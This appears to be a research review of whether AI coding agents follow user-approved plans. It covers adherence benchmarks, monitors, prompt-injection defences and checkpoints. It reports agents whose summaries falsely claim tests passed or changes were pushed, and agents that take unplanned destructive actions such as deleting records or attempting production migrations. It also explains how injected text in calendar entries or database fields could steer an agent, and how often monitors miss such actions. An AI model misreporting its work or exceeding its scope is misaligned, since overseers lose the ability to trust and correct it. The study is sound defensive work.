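This result suggests that a plan is least reliable at steps the agent would not have chosen itself, which are often the ones a user has edited. However, these changes were not corrections by a user, and an agent might respond differently to a person who explains why a step should change.

Removing one phase of the plan generally hurt success more than removing the whole plan. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended the run early. Its low compliance scores therefore partly reflect broken commands rather than a decision to depart from the plan.

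### Did agents that followed the plan do better?

With the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't. Compliance was also slightly higher in successful runs for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly lower for GPT-5 mini, but either difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5 mini's result probably reflects the difficulty of the bugs. The model often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were also the most likely to fail. For DeepSeek-R1, failure may instead lower the compliance score, because a run that breaks off early never reaches the later phases.

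Removing the plan is a better test of whether it helps. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and largest for DeepSeek-R1, which followed the plan least. Even a loosely followed plan can apparently keep an agent working on the problem for longer. But each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. After the researchers repeated the standard runs to exclude lucky results, 4 to 16 bugs per model were still fixed only without the plan. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, which it then repeatedly tried to satisfy.

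The researchers also tested 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training. Overall compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort alternating between reading and editing code, and often never reached validation. The sample is small, but it suggests that results from familiar benchmarks may overstate how well a plan predicts an agent's work on an unfamiliar project.

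### How often did agents complete every step in order?

In SWE-agent, the plan is four broad phases that somebody else wrote. Oota and colleagues tested agents that wrote their own plan for each task, which is closer to what a user sees in plan mode. They used three language models, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing software bugs.

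After writing its plan, the agent worked through the task one action at a time. It could see the plan but didn't have to follow it. A program then compared the actions with the plan and passed a run only if every step it could check appeared in the planned order. A run could pass even if the agent took extra actions between steps or some actions failed. The test therefore measures whether the agent attempted the checkable steps in order, but not whether it did anything harmful beyond the plan.

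The ranges below cover the three models. The first column of results includes plans of every length, including some with fewer than four steps.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
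| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, which omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper's text gives 66% to 69% for WebArena, but the detailed results range from 42% to 68%.

Long plans would do badly on this test even if agents were equally faithful to every step. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of carrying out each step in its proper place, independently of the others. It then passes the test on a plan of *n* steps with probability:

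Chance of passing = *q*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.8, the formula gives 33% for five steps, 21% for seven and 11% for ten. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern fairly well. It passed on 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven, so its faithfulness to each step may have barely changed. Gemma's pass rate fell from 50% to 5% over the same lengths, much faster than the formula predicts from its results on shorter plans.

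But long plans also differed from short ones in form. Gemma's simple step-by-step plans for ALFWorld averaged 4.3 steps, and it carried out 49% of them in full. Its plans that divided the task into subgoals averaged 10 steps, and it carried out fewer than 1% of them in full. Harder tasks may also need longer plans, so the decline doesn't show that splitting a step in two would alone make an agent less reliable.

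Some failures would not bother a user. An agent fails the test if it skips a planned step, such as opening a drawer, because the drawer is already open. Some plans listed alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop, and an agent that found the tomato in one place had no reason to check the other. Each run also had a limit of 24 actions on the environment, so some agents may have run out before completing their plans.

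Even people found it hard to say whether a run had followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough estimates, and the verdict on any single run is unreliable.

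### Why the same paper also reports much higher adherence

Oota and colleagues also calculated adherence as the share of planned steps that the agent completed. On ALFWorld, averages for the different forms of plan ranged from 79% to 100%. These scores and the strict test come from separate runs. In the runs behind these scores, software built for each form of plan controlled how the agent carried it out, whereas agents in the strict test could ignore their plans.

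Even within one set of runs, how closely agents appear to follow their plans depends heavily on the measure. With fixed plans on ALFWorld, the agents completed 86% to 93% of the steps on average, but completed the whole plan in only 54% to 73% of runs. The first range might reassure a user, but an agent can complete most of a plan and still skip a critical step, such as making a backup.

The scores of 100% need the most caution. Most come from plans that the agent could revise after each step, and the number of planned steps equaled the number completed. An agent that revises its plan as it works can follow the latest version perfectly and still end up far from the first, so a user who approved the first version can predict almost nothing from that score.

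High adherence on ALFWorld also did not carry over to software repair. With fixed plans on SWE-bench, the two models with published results completed only about 30% of the steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs, even though the software kept to the plan's structure. The limit on actions probably contributed to these low completion rates.

A plan's apparent quality was also a weak predictor of success. Another language model rated the ALFWorld plans for quality without seeing what the agent did. The correlation between its ratings and success on individual tasks was never stronger than 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

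### How far did agents depart from their plans in real sessions?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release of 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions. The researchers could measure departures from the plan in the 2,646 sessions that contained both a recognisable plan and a log of actions.

They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or other agents) and OTHER. They then calculated:

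Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*P* is the sequence of planned steps, |*P*| is the number of planned steps, and *L* is the sequence of actions in the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of items that appear in both sequences in the same order, even if other items come between them. Divergence is 0 if the whole plan appears in the log in order, and 1 if none of its steps appear.

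Suppose an agent plans to READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and NETWORK, but its log shows READ, EXECUTE, WRITE, WRITE. The longest common subsequence (LCS) has two actions, either READ then WRITE or READ then EXECUTE, so the divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

If the agent made both edits in the wrong file, the divergence would still be 0.5, because both would still be WRITE actions. A command that deletes a database and a command that runs the tests would probably both count as EXECUTE. The score can show that an agent skipped a kind of step, but not that it took the right kind of step on the wrong target.

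A low divergence score is weak evidence that the agent followed its plan, because extra actions never raise the score and a long log makes a low score easier to get. The typical plan had 6 steps, and the typical session had 59 actions. A log that repeats READ, WRITE, EXECUTE twenty times contains every plan of up to 20 steps made from those three types, in any order, so its divergence from all of them is 0.

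Other features of the method could make the measured divergence too high. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' messages, and 33 of the 171 steps checked by hand were not in the text. The researchers also combined two sources that seldom agreed, the agents' formal task lists and passing remarks such as "I'll read the config". Many of these remarks came after work had begun, so the score partly measures how well agents announce their next few actions, which should be easier than planning a whole task.

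Mean divergence was 0.357 and the median was 0.333, so in a typical session the agent did not carry out about a third of its planned steps in the planned order. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. The rest of the divergence presumably came from steps taken out of order or fewer times than planned. Agents carried out the whole plan in some sessions and none of it in others.

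The odds that a developer later changed or removed the agent's code were the same at high and low divergence from the plan (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that departing from a plan is a normal part of the work. That is plausible, but the divergence score is too coarse to catch many of the departures a developer would need to correct. Developers also change code when their own requirements change, whether or not the agent kept to its plan.

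### Final summaries and the original plan

A user who hasn't watched the run may rely on the agent's closing message to learn whether it followed the plan. On average, these messages referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a typical message made four claims about a session of 59 actions.

The researchers also tested whether summaries resembled the plan more than the work itself. With *R* as the sequence of actions that the summary describes, they defined a "repair" index:

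Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, but writes again instead of running the tests, so its log shows READ, WRITE, WRITE. If its summary describes reading, writing and testing, all three items match the plan and two of the three match the log. The index is the share matching the plan minus the share matching the log, or 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the summary is closer to the plan than to the log.

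Across all sessions with a plan, a log and a summary, the median index was 0, so summaries were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). The typical summary was closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan in the sessions with the highest divergence.

Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. When divergence is 0, the log contains the entire plan in order, so the summary must share with the log anything it shares with the plan, and the index cannot be above 0. The highest value the index can take rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and summary, and the relationship barely weakened, but this adjustment doesn't remove the built-in connection. The formulas don't force the index to be positive at high divergence,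 though, so the drift towards the plan is probably real, but weaker than the correlation suggests.

The log did not support some of the claims that the researchers checked by hand. In one summary, an agent said all tests had passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, an agent said it had pushed changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The researchers do not claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone. But a user who approves a plan and later reads only a matching summary may conclude that the agent followed the plan, when the log shows that it did not.

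### Do agents follow the plans that users approve?

None of the three studies isolates plans that a user had read and approved. In Liu and colleagues' study, the plans were part of the agent's standing instructions, and the agents that Oota and colleagues tested went from planning to acting with no user involved. Some of the developers in the real sessions may have approved a plan, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not analyse those plans separately.

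Studies in which users approve plans have mostly not measured whether the agent then follows them. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and compared it with an agent that started work immediately. The 24 participants could edit individual steps and then watch the agent mark each one as done. They liked plan mode better and refined the results less after using it, but the finished workbooks were similar. The research questions covered how people exchanged information with the agent, what they produced and how they felt about it, but not whether the agent kept to the approved steps. The plans had at most seven one-sentence steps without technical details, which made them easy to read but left the agent many different ways to follow them.

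Abdo and Brom (2026) provide the closest evidence on approved plans in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, which examines their own use of Claude Code in seven projects, including software, books and a research paper. They approved a specification, a plan and a task list before any work began. Each task then went to a separate agent with a list of the files it was allowed to change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the files in the project's output folder with an earlier inventory to find undeclared changes.

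The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, or 4.5%. Most came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from other software on the computer. The agents carrying out the tasks left only one undeclared change in the folder. They did well at doing nothing beyond the plan, which is the part of plan-following that the other studies measure least well.

The result is also narrow. The checks covered one folder and looked only for changes to files that no task had listed, so a harmful edit to a listed file would have passed. The main agent judged its own checks, and it sometimes recorded undeclared changes as clean. The study had no comparison group. The agents may have kept to their files because the researchers had approved the plan, or because each agent received one small task and an explicit list.

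An experiment by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom describe, suggests that explicitly stating the limits of a task helps keep an agent within them. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, attempted 76 pairs of harmless tasks. It acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but never did so when the instructions ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. The experiment varied the wording of the instructions, not whether a person had approved them, so a user might get much of the same benefit by stating the limits without reviewing a plan.

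Approval could also raise adherence by bringing the plan back to the agent's attention just before work starts, much as the reminders did for DeepSeek-V3, or by giving the user a chance to replace a vague step with a precise one. Even if approval has no effect on the agent, approved plans might predict the run better because users may have rejected plans the agent could not have carried out.

A user's edits could lower adherence if the agent reverts to its usual behavior, as Devstral-small did when the researchers moved a phase. Some Magentic-UI users complained that the agent ignored their changes. An average adherence score would hardly show this, because an agent that ignored only the employee's new rule for duplicate customers would still complete five of the six steps.

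Agents also follow users' standing instructions unevenly. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from the files in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents always followed many of the instructions and never followed many others. If agents follow corrections to a plan just as unevenly, a user can't treat 60% as the chance that the agent will follow a particular correction.

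Researchers could test how approval affects an agent's behavior by giving agents identical plans and randomly varying whether a user had approved them, edited them or not seen them. They would need to score the edited steps separately and check both the type and the target of each action.

The results may also differ for stronger models. The models in the two benchmark studies were older, smaller or cheaper than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the researchers did not compare the 15 model versions used in the real sessions. A more capable agent should make fewer malformed tool calls and lose track of a long plan less often, but it may depart from the plan more often when it finds a better way to do the task. GPT-5 mini skipped a phase when the bug was easy, and Devstral-small, a small model, followed the standard plan most closely.

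## Which departures from a plan matter, and can an agent be held to it?

An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the facts, so some steps should change once it has seen them. Measures of adherence to the plan can miss the departures that do the most harm. The table below applies the strict test that Oota and colleagues used to four hypothetical runs of the database migration. The test requires the planned steps to appear in order but allows extra actions.

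| What the agent does | Strict test | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the empty new tables before making the backup | Fail | None |
| Finds 400 records without an email address and leaves them out of the merging | Pass | A few duplicates remain |
| Also deletes past orders that match no customer, and doesn't mention it | Pass | The company loses sales records |
| Deletes the leftover records as planned, but from the live customer table | Pass | The company loses customer records |

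The test would fail only the harmless run. Creating empty tables early changes nothing, although a different reordering, such as making the backup after the deletion, could be disastrous. Leaving out the 400 records is a sensible revision because it avoids merging unrelated customers. But even a sensible revision may be worth checking with the employee, who might know that these customers registered by phone and could be matched by phone number instead.

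### Consequential choices that users never saw

The deleted orders differ from the early tables because the employee would have wanted a say in the deletion. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark around this idea. They look for decisions an agent made by itself that the user should have had a chance to confirm, whether or not a plan mentioned them.

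In this scheme, an agent must disclose a decision if it breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework or would probably have changed the user's choice. Less risky decisions that are easier to reverse are still worth disclosing if they affect something like cost, quality or scope. The agent doesn't need to disclose routine mechanics. But a user who approves a goal has not approved every choice the agent makes in pursuing it.

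To find real examples, the researchers searched SWE-chat, the collection of published coding sessions, for moments when a user corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or revised a requirement because of something the agent had done. They traced each objection to the decision that provoked it and cut off the record just before the user objected. They kept 100 sessions, with one objection from each. For each session, a language model drafted a reference answer stating what the agent had decided, what effect this had and what the user should have confirmed, and people corrected the drafts. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

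This method finds only the choices that users noticed. If an agent assumed that an empty marketing field meant consent and nobody complained during the session, the benchmark would not include the case. Automated monitors might do worse on these unnoticed choices, which are the ones users most need help with.

Eight language models each acted as a monitor, reading every session up to the cut-off and naming the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. Two other models graded the answers, giving 1 for a full match with the reference answer and 0.5 for a partial match. Average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though the monitors had been told that every session contained such a decision. The monitors did little or no reasoning before answering, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

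Sun and colleagues also wrote software that groups related messages and actions before the monitor reads them. This grouping raised scores for seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52.

A useful monitor must also avoid false alarms. The researchers tested three of the models for this on each part of the benchmark, using 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. Besides the real sessions, the benchmark has two artificial parts. In one, the researchers changed documented behaviour in working programs so that the existing tests still passed, much like a faithful step with a harmful detail. In the other, they deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to notice behaviour that the documentation no longer specified. The table gives the share of cases caught, then the share of false alarms, with the grouping software in use.

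| Monitor | Real sessions | Altered programs | Missing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% / 84% | 86% / 58% | 76% / 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% / 30% | 88% / 22% | 84% / 20% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 80% / 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in most of the real sessions, whether or not they warranted one, so its alarms carried little information. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but most of its alarms would still be false if consequential choices were rare. If one session in ten contained one, it would raise about five correct alarms and 14 false ones in 100 sessions. Users might soon start dismissing these alarms, as many do with permission prompts.

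All three monitors did better on the artificial cases. A written requirement may give a monitor something to check against, as an approved plan might. But the monitors also did well without the requirement, so it may matter more that the real sessions were longer, with more than twice as much text on average. When three monitors read the original traces, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

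More complete logs would probably not have helped. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of the same three monitors in the real sessions, and in every case the monitor's input contained the relevant events. Anthropic's testers made a similar mistake when they approved dangerous commands that they could see on the screen.

### Making software carry out the steps

If monitors miss so many consequential choices, preventing departures may work better than detecting them. A more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it had become better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

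Software can take an agent through its plan one step at a time, rather than relying on the agent to follow it. Oota and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against an agent that could see its plan but was free to ignore it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the best method raised task success from 0.48 to 0.92 on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified.

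| How the agent used a plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan shown but not enforced | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Plan revised after each step | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Several plans carried out, best result kept | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The method that scored 0.92 on ALFWorld carries out several plans and has a language model pick the most promising result, so its large gain did not come from holding the agent to one plan. Extra attempts explain only part of its advantage, because it also beat three unplanned runs judged in the same way. For a user who wants exactly the plan they approved carried out, the relevant result is the one for the fixed plan, which improved success by eight percentage points on ALFWorld and about one on SWE-bench.

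A fixed plan helped the weakest model much more, raising Gemma-4-26B's score from 0.15 to 0.52 on ALFWorld and from 0.13 to 0.25 on SWE-bench. The best structure also differed between benchmarks, and the agents were not good at choosing it. When DeepSeek selected the structure for each task itself, it scored 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.42 on SWE-bench.

These scores measure success rather than safety, so an agent that finished the database migration but also deleted past orders could count as successful. Some of the structures would also be dangerous on a live system. Software can try several plans for putting a mug in a simulated coffee machine and keep the best result, but it can't safely try several ways of deleting a company's records unless each attempt has its own copy of the database. An agent that revises its plan after each step may also finish with a plan the user never approved.

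### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A fixed plan has a clearer safety benefit against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called plan-then-execute. Despite its name, this defence has little to do with the experiment on editing an assistant's plans.

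The agent writes its plan, a list of actions, from the user's request alone, before it opens any file, web page or message that an outsider could have written. Software then carries out the plan, and nothing the agent reads later can add an action to it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, describes a version in which software also checks the plan against security rules before any step runs.

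Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and send an email to the boss's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot make the assistant write to anyone else, but can change what the email says, because the plan fixes the actions but leaves some of their arguments open. If the user instead asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to look up the addresses in the mailbox, and an attacker may be able to influence those too.

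The database has the same weakness. Suppose anyone can register on the company's website, and an attacker types an instruction into the customer name field. No step of the plan sends data anywhere, so the instruction cannot make the agent send out the customer table. But if the agent reads the names to decide which records are duplicates, the instruction might lead it to treat a real customer as a duplicate and delete that record in the next step, while still following the approved plan exactly.

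To close this gap, the agent can write a program that compares the fields, so that no language model reads the records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose this for agents that answer questions from databases, but they acknowledge that the agent can then no longer look at the results and judge whether they are good enough. In the migration, it would not notice the 400 missing email addresses unless it had written a check for them in advance.

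Another option is to give each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. If the question is whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it but cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. This works only for tasks that can be divided into yes-or-no questions about individual documents.

How much flexibility an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for most email and calendar requests, because the request usually determines the actions. A fixed plan works badly when each action depends on the result of the one before. They match plan-then-execute to three of their ten example applications. Their software engineering agent, which can hardly list its edits before it has read the code, is not among the three.

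Plan mode does not provide this protection, because the agent investigates before it writes the plan. A malicious instruction in a file it reads could shape the plan. The user might spot the result when reviewing the plan, unless it is a detail that the plan leaves out.

### Limiting permissions to what the plan needs

Permissions can restrict the arguments that a fixed list of steps leaves open. In the simplest version, the agent commits in advance to the tools it needs, and the software disables the rest. But the limits have to cover the targets of an action as well as its type. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant with only the commands for finding and moving files could still be tricked into putting confidential files on a public network drive.

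For the migration, the employee could create a temporary login that can read the old tables, write to the new ones and delete only from a table set aside for leftover records. The database would then block any attempt by the agent to delete past orders or live customer records, even if nobody was watching. These limits would not stop the agent from merging a married couple into one customer, because merging uses only permissions that the task requires.

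Somebody also has to turn the plan into permissions, which is hard when a step like "delete the leftover records" doesn't name a table. A plan that lists its targets takes longer to read but is easier to enforce. Abdo and Brom's lists of permitted files came close to this, although their checks did not block undeclared changes. An agent may also have a good reason to need something outside its limits, and someone then has to decide whether to change the plan.

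### Returning to the user when the plan changes

Sun and colleagues built a version of this for Codex. Their software prompts Codex to review its own work at set points. Before Codex carries out a plan, it checks whether the plan leaves an important choice open. Before it reports back, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions and whether it changed its approach in a way that needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval.

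Codex attempted each of five research tasks, adapted from real failures, once with the software and once without it. In one task, Codex had to compare a new search method with saved results from an old one. The usual way of running the experiment failed, so Codex switched to a fallback that generated random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. Without the review, Codex mentioned the fallback but reported that the settings were the same. With the review, it found the difference, corrected it, reran the experiment and told the user.

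In another task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. The choice raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33. With the review, Codex asked first, and the user also chose accuracy, though another user might have found the loss of recall unacceptable.

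Five hand-picked tasks, each run once per condition, cannot show how often such a review works. Codex also judged its own changes, and the monitors' results on real sessions suggest that language models often misjudge which choices matter. For the most harmful actions, a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement would be more reliable. For example, the software could pause and ask the user whenever the agent requests a permission that the approved plan didn't need. It would then ask before letting the agent delete past orders, but not when the agent only rearranged harmless steps.

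The timing of the question matters as much as its trigger. Codex checks for changes of approach when it is about to report back. An experiment can still be rerun at that point, but it is too late to prevent a table from being deleted. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that checkpoints belong before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late.

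Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards they described clearly. Forty clearly described how the software controls an agent's access to tools, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints are, and only two how to recover from a wrong action. The sample was not representative, and some systems may have safeguards that their documentation leaves out. But a user who relies on public documentation often won't be able to tell whether an agent would ask before making an unplanned deletion.

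## How should a user divide attention between the plan and the run?

A user who can't count on the agent to stop at the right moment has to decide how much attention to give the plan and how much to give the run. By 2026, some developers were arguing that they should stop reviewing plans.

### Is plan mode obsolete?

In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) draws this conclusion from the failure of Nuanced, Nadeem's desktop coding app. Users discussed an idea, answered the agent's questions and approved a written specification before coding began. Early users had little interest in the specification. It was long, and Nadeem found AI-generated text painful to read. The team added a guided tour of the important parts, but this put more text on the screen. Meanwhile, models got better at exploring a codebase and making reasonable assumptions, so they needed fewer instructions. The fixed sequence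 also hindered users, because people often learn what they want by trying something and reacting to it.

This is one builder's experience, and the length of Nuanced's specifications may explain part of the failure. Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, says that plan mode tempts people into complexity. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, never really used it because an early version kept asking for approval, which is a complaint about the software more than about planning. Companies that make agents still promote plan mode. Google added it to its command-line agent in March 2026 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). Anthropic's lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches engineers to correct the plan first because rework is slow once the code exists.

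The Excel experiment by Kumar and colleagues offers some evidence on each of Nadeem's claims, although its tasks were small and easy to redo.

A better model can infer more from the files, but not a preference that nobody has written down. In the database example, it might detect that two first names share an email address, but nothing in the tables shows that an empty marketing field means refusal. Participants in the experiment answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked in plan mode, and 37% of their new requirements came from those answers. Without plan mode, they stated about as many requirements in total, but 35% of the new ones came after they saw the agent's changes, compared with 10% in plan mode. The finished workbooks were similar, so stating a preference late did little lasting harm, but it would matter more if the agent had already deleted customer records.

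The results on whether people use the plan itself partly support Nadeem's distinction between planning and the document it produces. Only 7% of new requirements came from seeing the plan, or roughly one for every two plans, and only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first draft. The plans had at most seven sentences, so one new requirement for every two plans could still justify a minute's reading. A plan that short could reveal a misread goal just as quickly, but the researchers didn't count misread goals. They also compared a short plan with no plan, so their results can't show whether people catch more errors in a short plan than in a long one.

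Some participants preferred to learn by trying. Seven said that refining the result was easier or quicker without plan mode, and tasks took an average of 8.8 minutes without it and 10.4 with it. Six others combined planning and trying by running only the first few steps of the plan and then looking at the result. The employee could similarly let the agent merge 100 customers in a copy of the database and check them before approving the rest.

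Without a plan, the user has to rely more on supervising the run, which gets harder as runs become longer and more numerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and only 41 of 203 logged or audited agents' actions. Nadeem accepts that understanding the work matters more when several agents run in parallel, but considers plan mode the wrong tool for it. The survey shows that close review is hard but not that plans make up for it, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over plan mode. An agent may also stray from the plan during a long run. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

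The case against plan mode is therefore strongest for long documents and for work that is easy to redo. For the database, a few questions and a short plan still seem worth the employee's time.

### Choosing a few moments to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should pause during a run so that the user can check its work. Frequent checks take time, but an error that the user finds late takes longer to trace and forces the agent to redo more steps. If each step has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that the first error since the last check occurs at step *m* is *p*^(*m*−1)·(1 − *p*). For each possible position of the next check, the researchers calculate:

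Expected time = time to check + P(no error) × time for the remaining steps + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (time to find the error, correct it and redo the work + time for the remaining steps)

A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the schedule with the lowest expected time.

The researchers tested these schedules with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 264.7 seconds on average when participants checked only at the end and 228.9 seconds with scheduled checks, or 13.5% less. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. 39 of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

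The large saving on early errors suggests that it is worth catching a misread goal before the agent builds on it, although participants were checking completed steps, not a plan. The average saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks on those runs would only add time. The researchers also assumed in their model that people recognise a wrong result when they check it, but participants in their own preliminary study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 runs.

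A bigger problem for the database example is that the model accounts only for time. For a 16-step task with *p* = 0.99, the model's best schedule is a single check at the end, but about 15% of such runs would contain an error by then (1 − 0.99¹⁶). That may be acceptable when editing a photograph, but in the migration, a check at the end would come after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

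A rough calculation shows why the stakes matter so much. A check is worth making if:

Chance the action is wrong × chance the user catches it × loss prevented > cost of the user's time

The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that the user's time is worth $60 an hour and that 1% of the agent's actions are wrong. Each answer then costs about 27 cents. If users catch 14% of the wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $190. Deleting the live customer table would cost far more than that, but an edit that the user can undo in a minute would not.

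### Handing routine checks to software

A prompt for every action also prevents the user from starting a large task and walking away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. A classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

It also seems to raise few false alarms. According to gu-log (2026), a secondary summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which completed only slightly less legitimate work.

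But these systems miss some dangerous actions. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. That is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a safety company, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's normal behaviour, so the classifier may miss ordinary mistakes at a different rate.

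Software is probably also better at recognising harm than at judging whether the work is what the user wanted. The classifier's default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. It does take the request into account, and when someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, it blocked the agent from using a role with full administrative control. But excessive access is a familiar danger. Merging the records of two customers who share an email address breaks no security rule, and the classifier cannot detect that they are a married couple. The comparison between harm and unwanted work is an inference from the rules, because the published tests measured dangerous actions and not unwanted results.

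Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes production changes such as the database migration. The company has logged an incident in which an agent attempted migrations against a production database because it took more initiative than the user intended.

### Four arrangements for the database migration

Suppose the migration takes 100 actions. Two of them, deleting the leftover records and connecting the website to the new database, would be hard to undo. The estimates below assume that the employee needs two minutes to read the plan. They also assume that an ordinary prompt takes 16 seconds and a detailed one 33, as in Hossain and colleagues' study.

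| Arrangement | Errors likely to remain | Employee's attention | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review only | Flaws missed in the plan; wrong details and unplanned actions in the run | About 2 minutes | Experiments show these errors; reading time is assumed |
| Prompt for every action | A bad merging rule; most dangerous commands, especially late in the run | About 27 minutes, spread over the whole run | Experiments measured detection and decision times |
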